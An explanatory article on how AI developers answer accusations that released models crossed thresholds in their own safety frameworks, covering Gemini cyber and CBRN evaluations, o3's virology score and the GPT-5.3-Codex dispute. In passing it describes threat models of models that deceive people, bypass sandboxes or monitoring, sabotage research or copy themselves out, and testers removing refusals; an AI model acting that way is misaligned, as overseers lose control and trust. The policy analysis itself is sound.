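# How AI developers rebut claims that released models crossed safety thresholds

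## What does it take to show that a released model crossed a safety threshold?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and commits to precautions if a model turns out to have them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the policies of twelve companies. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish one and follow it.

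Critics sometimes accuse a developer of breaking its own safety framework. They usually claim that the company released a model with a capability the company had classed as dangerous, but without the precautions the framework requires for that capability. Developers have given five replies: the critic's evidence does not measure the threshold, the test conditions were unrepresentative, the model did not meet a condition in the framework's wording, the safeguards were already in place, or comparable models were already public. The strength of each reply depends on how the frameworks work.

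### If-then commitments

Looking back on its own policy, Anthropic (2026) describes it as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeds a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability in an area such as biology relevant to weapons, then the company should introduce stricter safeguards. These can include misuse safeguards, which stop people from using the model to cause harm, and security controls, which stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). For some thresholds, they also include misalignment safeguards, which guard against a model that itself acts deceptively or without authorization.

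Developers test a model, and people then judge whether the results show that it crossed a threshold. The tests are indirect because developers won't let a model help build a real weapon to see whether it can. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a new model first goes through automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the real threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The group can conclude whether the model crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to draw out the dangerous ability. Its conclusion reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not a score alone. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects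 it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The other two companies also keep the decision in-house. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that applied from May 2025 to February 2026, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) gave corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council the job of approving response plans. A critic who says that a model crossed a threshold is therefore contradicting people who have seen more of the evidence than the critic, but who also work for the company that wants to release the model.

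### One threshold from each developer

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a model as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI requires safeguards for High models before release, and for Critical models during development as well.

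The required safeguards differ by area. High capability in biology requires security controls and misuse safeguards. High capability in cybersecurity requires both of these, plus misalignment safeguards for large-scale use inside the company. High capability in self-improvement requires only security controls.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines each CCL as the minimum ability a model would need for one of them. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), a model reaches the CCL named "Cyber uplift level 1" if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help beyond what the attacker would otherwise have, and Google DeepMind measures the additional harm against a world without generative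 AI.

Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below each CCL, a test result indicating that a model may reach the CCL before the company next assesses it. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and draws up a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. The company can release a model that has reached a misuse CCL itself only if an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risk far enough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe.

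Anthropic's best-known threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under its 2025 policy, a model reaches the threshold if it has the ability "to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic must then apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. The policy requires Anthropic to show that a model is far enough below the threshold. If Anthropic cannot rule the capability out, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold, so the use of ASL-3 safeguards does not by itself show that a model has the capability.

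The "then" half of Anthropic's policy has since become looser. Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It still commits to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices with chemical or biological weapons. For more advanced capabilities, much of the stricter material is now among the recommendations. Whether an allegation against an Anthropic model holds can therefore depend on the model's release date, because the company has issued nine versions of the policy since 2023.

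None of the three definitions contains a number. They depend on the words "significantly", "sufficient" and "bottlenecks", and reasonable people can disagree about what each one means. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind's cyber uplift level required a cut of an order of magnitude or more in the attacker's costs or resources. Google DeepMind dropped that figure in the September version, where it also concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

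Anthropic found preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic (2026) also determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, while admitting that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Outsiders relying on a public benchmark score should expect even more difficulty, because they lack the full access that Anthropic has to its own models.

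### The allegation as an argument

Put carefully, the claim that a developer released a model in breach of its own framework needs four premises:

1. The model has the capability that the threshold describes.
2. Under the framework, a model with that capability must have certain safeguards.
3. Those safeguards were missing when the duty applied.
4. Nothing in the framework excuses the gap.

If all four are true, the developer broke its commitment. The critic has to establish all of them, so the developer can rebut the accusation by successfully challenging any one.

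Premise 1 is about what the model can do, and a test score can be strong or weak evidence of that. Premise 2 depends on the details of the framework's text. For example, if a model is High under OpenAI's framework only in self-improvement, a complaint that it lacks misuse safeguards fails at premise 2, however capable the model is, because that threshold requires only security controls.

Premise 3 depends on timing. OpenAI's duty for a High model applies at release, and Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model externally, so a gap during internal testing may not breach either policy. Premise 3 also depends on how weak a safeguard must be before it counts as missing. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the text sets no level of assurance,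 and so amounts to little of a commitment. That reading of the phrase seems right. If so, critics can easily prove premise 3 when a safeguard is wholly absent, but will find it very hard to prove when a safeguard is merely poor.

Premise 4 covers the exceptions. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, let the company use interim measures that provided the same level of assurance if it could not implement ASL-3 immediately. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have provisions that take into account what other developers have released.

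Each of the five defenses denies one premise.

| Defense | What the developer claims | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|
| Test measure | The evidence is a benchmark score or a warning sign, which is not the threshold | 1 |
| Elicitation | The testers brought out the ability under unrepresentative conditions | 1 |
| Wording | The framework sets a condition that the model did not meet | 2 |
| Safeguards | The required safeguards were already in place | 3 |
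| Comparable models | Models of similar ability were already public | 4 |

Elicitation is testers' attempt to get the best performance from a model, through prompts, tools, extra computation or the removal of refusals. A developer that uses either of the first two defenses may be claiming that the model lacks the capability, or only that the critic has not shown that the model has it. The second, weaker claim can be correct even if the model has crossed the threshold.

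The comparable-models defense is an objection to premise 4 rather than premise 1 because a rival's release doesn't change the baseline for the threshold. OpenAI defines its High biology threshold by comparison with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. A rival's release also cannot make a developer's model less capable. It may lower the marginal risk, which is the risk that one more release adds given what people can already do, and a framework may let the developer act on that.

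A developer can use several defenses together without contradicting itself. For example, it can say that the model is below the threshold and that the safeguards were running anyway. But each claim depends on its own facts, so either could be wrong even if the other is right.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Alder has a framework with one threshold, which a model crosses if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Alder commits to monitoring customers' accounts for signs of hacking before it offers such a model to the general public. It may skip the monitoring if an equally capable model is already public without it, provided Alder announces that it is relying on this exception.

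Alder releases a model, Alder 3, in March. In April a university team reports that Alder 3 took over seven of ten simulated networks. In May Alder announces a new account-monitoring system, and the team concludes that Alder broke its framework.

On premise 1, Alder can point out that the simulated networks had no defenders watching them, so scoring seven out of ten on them is easier than meeting the threshold. It can also object that the team switched off the model's refusals and gave it a hundred attempts at each network, which no customer could do. On premise 2, Alder might say that the March release went only to business customers and that the duty concerns the general public. On premise 3, it might say that an older monitoring system had been running since March and that the May announcement was an upgrade. On premise 4, it could name a rival's model that had been public since January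 with no monitoring.

Some of these replies can be checked only with evidence from outside the framework, while others need only a close reading of it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the older system was running on Alder's computers in March unless Alder shows them. But the framework requires Alder to announce that it is relying on the exception, so the reply about the rival's model fails if Alder never did, even if everything Alder says about the rival is true.

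### Three verdicts

From here on, each defense gets one of three verdicts. A defense *held up* if later evidence supported it. It was *undercut* if independent findings or the developer's own later disclosures contradicted a factual claim it relied on. It is *untested* if no such evidence exists. A developer repeating its claim does not count as later evidence.

If an independent institute reran the April test with defenders in place and Alder 3 made no progress, the test-measure defense would hold up. If Alder instead published a report in October showing that Alder 3 had broken into a well-defended test network in February, before release, that would undercut the defense, even if Alder's criticism of the university's test was fair. If neither happens, the defense is untested, which doesn't mean it is false. It may never be tested, because Alder holds most of the relevant evidence.

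The verdicts cover the facts in a defense, not whether it reads the framework sensibly. A defense can be factually correct and still rely on a strained reading.

News that a newer, stronger model has reached the threshold is usually worthless as evidence that an earlier one did. Suppose Alder 4 comes out in December and Alder concedes that it can break into well-defended networks. That wouldn't confirm the university team's claim about Alder 3, because models improve from one release to the next. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below its CCLs because it expects such improvement.

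In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then unreleased, and that it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Both assessments can be correct, so the announcement about Astra does not support the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol was already Critical. It does not support the High assessment either, because OpenAI was only restating it. A newer model's status is even weaker evidence about an older model when that status is precautionary. Anthropic had judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 safeguards. In May 2025 it launched the next model, Claude Opus 4, with those safeguards before determining whether they were needed, so their use on Opus 4 is very little evidence of what Sonnet 3.7 could do.

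Retesting the released model gives better evidence. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", so a retest with better tools might well find abilities that the first round missed. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. If a retest finds the capability, and its methods and threshold definition fit the original commitment, the result supports premise 1 in a way that a successor's results cannot.

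## Is a warning sign or a benchmark score the same as the threshold?

A developer that uses the test-measure defense accepts the critic's evidence but denies that it shows what the threshold describes. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 models, released in 2025, are a useful example because the company had set two thresholds in advance, an alert threshold and a higher CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel, both reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Deep Think also reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google concluded that neither model had reached a cyber CCL, but it was much less sure whether Deep Think had reached a CBRN CCL.

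### Why the alert comes first

Google's alert thresholds leave a margin for progress between rounds of early-warning evaluations, its regular tests for skills that a model at the CCL would need. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), if a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round will reach the CCL. This only works if progress is fairly smooth, so Google also tests after exceptional jumps in ability. An alert means only that one of the next few models might reach the CCL. A developer is therefore right to say that an alert doesn't show a model has crossed the threshold, but it still needs to know how close the model is.

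Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) applied when the 2.5 models came out. Under it, the company judges how close a model is to the CCL, with help from outside experts if needed, and bases its response plan on that judgment. The plan may just add more testing if the model is still far from the CCL, but it can put release or further development on hold if the available safeguards might not be enough.

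Google must make a safety case only once a model reaches the CCL, so a critic who treats an alert as the CCL would be faulting Google for skipping a step that was not yet required. But the distinction between an alert and the CCL doesn't show that a particular model is below the CCL. Showing that requires the assessment that follows the alert, which Version 2.0 does not commit Google to publishing.

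### What Gemini 2.5 Pro could do

Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental", in late March 2025. Outsiders still had nothing to check on April 9, when Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not published a model card. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". After a card appeared, Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had called it "meager".

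The May 9 version of the card gives detailed results from two sets of cyber tests. In the first, the model has to break into a simulated server and find a hidden piece of information. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. The second set covers four skills that real attackers need: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. The model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, where "hard" means the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional.

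At the time, a model still had to cut an attacker's costs tenfold, compared with 2024 AI tools, to reach the cyber uplift CCL. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach it, because the model struggled with most of the hard challenges, "which are representative of real-world scenarios". The company began putting a response plan in place, with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. It repeated some of the cyber tests on an updated version in May and reached the same conclusion.

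Google acknowledged that a poor score on the first set of tests could rule out full automation of attacks but not uplift, because a model might still speed up human attackers in phases the tests did not cover. Google used the second set as a proxy for uplift. But the card has no estimate of how much cheaper an attack becomes when a model can solve 4 of the 12 hard challenges, and it doesn't give the score that triggered the alert.

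### From solved challenges to cheaper attacks

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes how the company connects test results to costs. Its staff studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases. For each attack, they asked one or two experts what each phase had cost, then estimated how much of the phase AI could foreseeably automate.

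The arithmetic behind such an estimate is simple. Suppose phase *i* accounts for a share *s*ᵢ of an attack's cost, and the model removes a fraction *a*ᵢ of that phase's cost. The attack then becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / (1 − Σ *s*ᵢ*a*ᵢ).

To reduce an attack's cost tenfold, a model must remove 90% of the total. If a hypothetical attack costs $1 million and a model fully automates the phases that make up 60% of that cost, the attacker still pays $400,000, a reduction of only 2.5 times. The model might have excellent scores on those phases and still be far below the CCL. This is the best argument for the test-measure defense, and critics can't rebut it by citing scores alone.

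The same arithmetic can also weaken the developer's case. Suppose a model can do every phase of an attack except one that accounts for 5% of the cost. It will fail every test that requires it to complete an attack alone. But a human attacker who handles that phase could carry out the $1 million attack for $50,000, which is well past a tenfold reduction.

Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, including two where it found an unintended shortcut that Google's experts judged to have made little difference. Google could no longer say that the model struggled with most of them. It relied instead on 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. Based on these preliminary results, Google DeepMind concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the CCL.

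| Model | Hard skill challenges solved | Complete attacks solved | Google's cyber classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 4 of 12 | Not reported | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | 4 of 12 | Not reported | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 | Alert reached, CCL not reached |

Moving to a harder test was reasonable. The older challenges cover single tasks, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, and Google had expected them to become too easy for models. But a score of 0 of 13 mainly shows that the model can't complete these attacks by itself. The CCL is about help to human attackers, who can take over where the model gets stuck. In May, Google had made the same point about its older tests. To rule out uplift, Google would need to show how far the model got in each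 attack and what that progress would save an attacker. The main text of the November report gives neither.

The scores in the table aren't perfectly comparable either. Google made a few of the challenges harder before it tested Deep Think. In November, it also credited its 2.5 models with 6 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 4 in the earlier cards. The increase might come from more attempts, a better test setup or a later version of the model.

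### Deep Think and CBRN weapons

Google released Deep Think on August 1, 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company ran its full set of evaluations because the model differed so much from earlier ones. The results table lists most of the CCLs as "CCL not reached", but the entry for CBRN weapons is "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached".

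The alert came mainly from expert judgment rather than a benchmark score. Eight company experts and seven outside experts tried to get the model to help with specific attack scenarios. They estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought it helped substantially more than web searches with some parts of an attack. Outside testers' interim results were more mixed. The model gave some actionable technical help but also made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

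Press coverage blurred the distinction between the alert threshold and the CCL. *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, reported that the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", and then that it "may have reached" the CBRN alert threshold. This misplaces the uncertainty, because Google was sure that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold but unsure whether it had reached the CCL. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of that nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, keeps the two apart. Its entry on Google's cyber results reports that the alert threshold was crossed but the CCLs were not reached.

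Google did not use the test-measure defense for Deep Think's CBRN abilities at launch. It said it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL, and released it with misuse safeguards and a safety case that an internal council had reviewed. If Deep Think did reach the CCL, Google's compliance depended on those safeguards.

### What became of the 2025 judgments

Google revised its position on Deep Think in November 2025. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind wrote that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met" for CBRN weapons. It also said it had confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think were below the cyber CCL. It did not include the analysis behind either statement.

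The CBRN statement is also hard to assess because Google had reworded the CCL in September. The old version described significant help to a "low-resourced actor" that substantially increased the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. The new one covers "low to medium resourced actors" and requires additional expected harm "at severe scale". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, said that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the most critical threats. Google didn't specify which wording it had applied when it cleared Deep Think. Even if the model fell short of the new wording, it could still have met the old one, which was in force when Google released the model.

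The alert threshold seems to have moved as well. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and about as well on a test of virology troubleshooting. Yet Google placed it below the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. Google said its updated framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The change may well be an improvement, since Google's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers mostly saved time and added little to what was already on the web. But it means a newer model can fall below an alert threshold without being less capable.

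An outside study by Panoplia Laboratories came closer to a direct measure. It was a randomized trial of whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work in a biological threat scenario more than the internet alone did. Google considered the preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro but published none of the figures. The trial did not settle whether Deep Think, the model that had set off the CBRN alert, had reached the threshold.

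Google's claims about the 2.5 models are therefore untested. In November it repeated or extended its own conclusions, and outsiders have no published evidence to check them against.

In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the new model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, and was again above the alert threshold and below the CCL. The card gives scores for AI research tasks but none for cyber. It also places the model below the CBRN alert threshold, although the model could provide "highly accurate and actionable information". In May 2025, Google thought a model might reach the cyber CCL within a few months, but nine months and several stronger models later, it had not reported one that did. The margin above the alert threshold may always have been wide, or the CCL may have become harder to reach when Google rewrote it, but people outside the company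 can't tell from the published results.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) includes a Tracked Capability Level for CBRN weapons. That level would suit a model like Deep Think, which helped with parts of an attack but perhaps not enough to meet the CCL. Google set no such level for cyberattacks, where its models repeatedly set off alerts.

Version 3.1 also allows Google to respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This is sensible when the alert was triggered too early. But the 2025 card described the alert thresholds as internal, and if Google keeps them private, outsiders cannot tell whether two models were tested against the same threshold.

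Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, follows the new scheme. It assesses the CCL and the tracked level separately for CBRN weapons, but only the CCL for cyber. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported on October 28 that Google had restricted its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected cybersecurity defenders. Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on November 10, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). A restricted launch is a precaution and doesn't show that a model has reached a CCL.

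### A virology score and OpenAI's o3

Critics who rely on a public benchmark have more to prove than critics who cite one of Google's alerts, because the designers of a public benchmark usually aren't thinking of any particular company's threshold. Google chose its alert thresholds with its CCLs in mind.

Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

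OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and classified it as below High in biology, while warning that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification in August. Both decisions were precautionary, made without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. They provide almost no evidence about o3 because they concerned newer models.

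The virology score does not by itself show that o3 had already reached the High threshold. That threshold concerns how much a model helps someone with basic training create a known threat. A model that outscores experts on written questions may still be of little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask, can't tell which answers are wrong, or lacks the manual skill to follow the correct ones. The test also leaves out other stages, such as obtaining materials. OpenAI could fairly say that a score of 43.8% on this test was not the threshold.

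A high score still matters, because it removes one reason for thinking a model is safe. Google DeepMind says it uses multiple-choice questions because they test knowledge that is necessary, but not sufficient, for causing severe harm. If so, a low score is good evidence that a model is below the threshold, because the model lacks something an attacker would need. A high score is only weak evidence that the model is above it. After o3's result, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model knew too little virology to be dangerous. It needed another reason for classifying o3 as below High, and that classification remains untested.

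### Do developers have the measure that critics lack?

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* on AI Lab Watch, his site tracking AI companies' safety practices. He argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish test results that often look strong, then conclude that their models are not dangerous without explaining how the conclusion follows. He thought this was especially true of biology and cyber. If a benchmark score is too indirect to prove that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can't simply cite the same kind of score to prove that it hasn't.

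Low scores can rule a capability out, which gives developers a partial answer. In May 2025, Google had no dedicated test for one of its CCLs, the ability to accelerate AI research substantially, for instance to twice its 2020–2024 rate. Google DeepMind answered "Likely no" to whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached it, because the model performed far worse than human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. A model that struggles with tasks lasting a few hours is unlikely to double the pace of a whole field, and an outsider can follow and judge that reasoning.

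This answer doesn't work when scores are high. When Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges, Google needed a positive argument that the model's remaining weaknesses kept it below the CCL. Google has evidence that outsiders lack, including test transcripts and the judgment of experts who reviewed them. That evidence could justify its confidence, but readers of the report can't assess it because they haven't seen it.

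Google DeepMind's own rule makes the objection stronger. The company says that if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it will label the model accordingly and apply safeguards. Under that rule, Google has to be able to rule out the capability, so it isn't enough to reply that a critic has failed to prove it.

Google could have reported its biology testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro in more detail. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute rated the detail in that reporting as moderate and the detail in Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 as high. Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations, including a trial of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a bioweapon. More direct tests won't always settle the matter, and Anthropic's later laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Still, a developer could state before testing which result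 would lead it to conclude that a model had crossed the threshold. For the cyber CCL, Google could publish the cost reduction it estimates for each model and the figure it would count as "sufficient uplift". Critics could then dispute the estimate instead of arguing about whether a score of 11 out of 12 challenges is high.

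## Can a condition in the framework's wording excuse missing safeguards?

A developer can accept that its model reached, or may have reached, a threshold and still deny that its framework required the safeguard a critic says is missing. OpenAI argued this in February 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for long programming tasks and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability, but it could not rule this out. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the company's preset levels on all three of its main cyber tests. A High cyber rating calls for three kinds of protection. The card describes security controls and misuse safeguards, but OpenAI did not claim to have the third kind, adequate misalignment safeguards. It was monitoring its own staff's use of Codex, but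 only after the fact, and it conceded that this did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it assesses whether its safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI had therefore come close to conceding premise 3, that the safeguards were missing, so its defense depended on disputing premise 2, that the framework required them.

### The Midas Project's charge

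The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, February 10, 2026), the group said that the High rating triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. It also said that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because the company's previous, weaker model led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

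OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but agreed that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the misalignment safeguards were needed only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" such autonomy. A spokesperson said the company had relied on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

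Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was blaming the wording to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed.

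This argument conflates what the framework says with what the model can do. OpenAI's defense works only if, when GPT-5.3-Codex was released, the framework already made autonomy a condition for requiring safeguards, and the model did not meet that condition.

### Was the condition in the framework?

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. This includes tricking people if the attack requires it. The framework mentions this ability in its entry on High cyber capability, but not in the place where OpenAI later put it.

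| Document | Where autonomy appears | When misalignment safeguards are due |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | In the description of the risk | "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| OpenAI's system card (February 2026) | In the duty itself | When High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the column of the framework's table that describes the risks of a High model. OpenAI warns there that a model that has long-range autonomy and could also bypass sandboxes or monitoring might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The table's safeguards column requires misalignment safeguards without mentioning autonomy.

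There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's reading. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and under the framework, staff are supposed to work out how harm could occur before choosing safeguards. The entry describes only one way for a misaligned model to cause harm, and that way requires long-range autonomy. A model without that ability could not cause the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent.

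But OpenAI did write one condition, large-scale internal deployment, into the safeguards column, and it could have put a second one there if it had wanted to. A separate table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, also counts against OpenAI. It lists a misalignment safeguards report as the response to a model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any tracked area. If the cyber entry applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would mostly repeat that rule. It wouldn't be entirely redundant, since OpenAI calls the responses in the separate table "potential", but the critics' reading gives the cyber entry a clearer purpose.

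People disagreed about this passage before any model depended on it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists misalignment safeguards for High cyber capability with the qualifier "probably", and a footnote adds that they might apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy. By contrast, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a commentary from the weeks after the framework came out, treats the safeguards as mandatory for a High cyber model and doesn't mention the autonomy condition.

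Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, held to that reading after the release. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026), he called the passage unambiguous and concluded that OpenAI had violated its framework. He also reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the company's explanation unconvincing. Their reading is the better one, but "unambiguous" is too strong, because a careful critic of OpenAI had noticed the same uncertainty months earlier.

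The choice of reading matters less than either side suggested. An appendix to the framework lists several claims that OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat requires. So even if the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI could have met its duty by proving that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

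OpenAI had to show more under the critics' reading than under its own. The critics' reading required positive evidence that the model lacked the ability, set out in a Safeguards Report for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to assess. Under OpenAI's reading, it seems to have been enough that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability in the tests the company happened to have.

### Release and internal use

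OpenAI must have misuse safeguards in place when it releases a model, but it needs misalignment safeguards only when it uses the model at large scale itself, because the danger is that the model will sabotage the company's research or copy itself out of its systems. Selling GPT-5.3-Codex to the public therefore did not trigger the misalignment safeguards, and OpenAI could have released the model without them if few people at the company had used it.

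OpenAI appears to have used the model extensively inside the company. It wrote that its "large-scale monitoring system" covered all internal use of Codex through its standard tools. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, it said the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. The framework does not define "large-scale", but OpenAI based its reply to the Midas Project on autonomy, not on the amount of internal use.

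OpenAI's late clarification also looks worse if large-scale internal use began before February 5. The duty would then have begun before that date too, and OpenAI would have explained how it interpreted the duty only after it had to comply.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex have long-range autonomy?

OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and no settled score for deciding whether a model has it. It relied on proxies and named one, Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks using a computer's command line. The model's Terminal-Bench score below comes from Mowshowitz, and the other results come from OpenAI, including those of Irregular, a security company that tested the model before release.

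| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64% | 77.3% |
| OpenAI's Cyber Range (complete attacks on simulated networks) | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular, network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular, evading detection | 52% | 53% |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints) | Not reported | None solved |

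Several of these results suggest growing autonomy. One of the newly solved Cyber Range scenarios required the model to control a machine over unreliable connections by repeatedly guessing and waiting. OpenAI itself said the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after at least 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and tens of hours of work.

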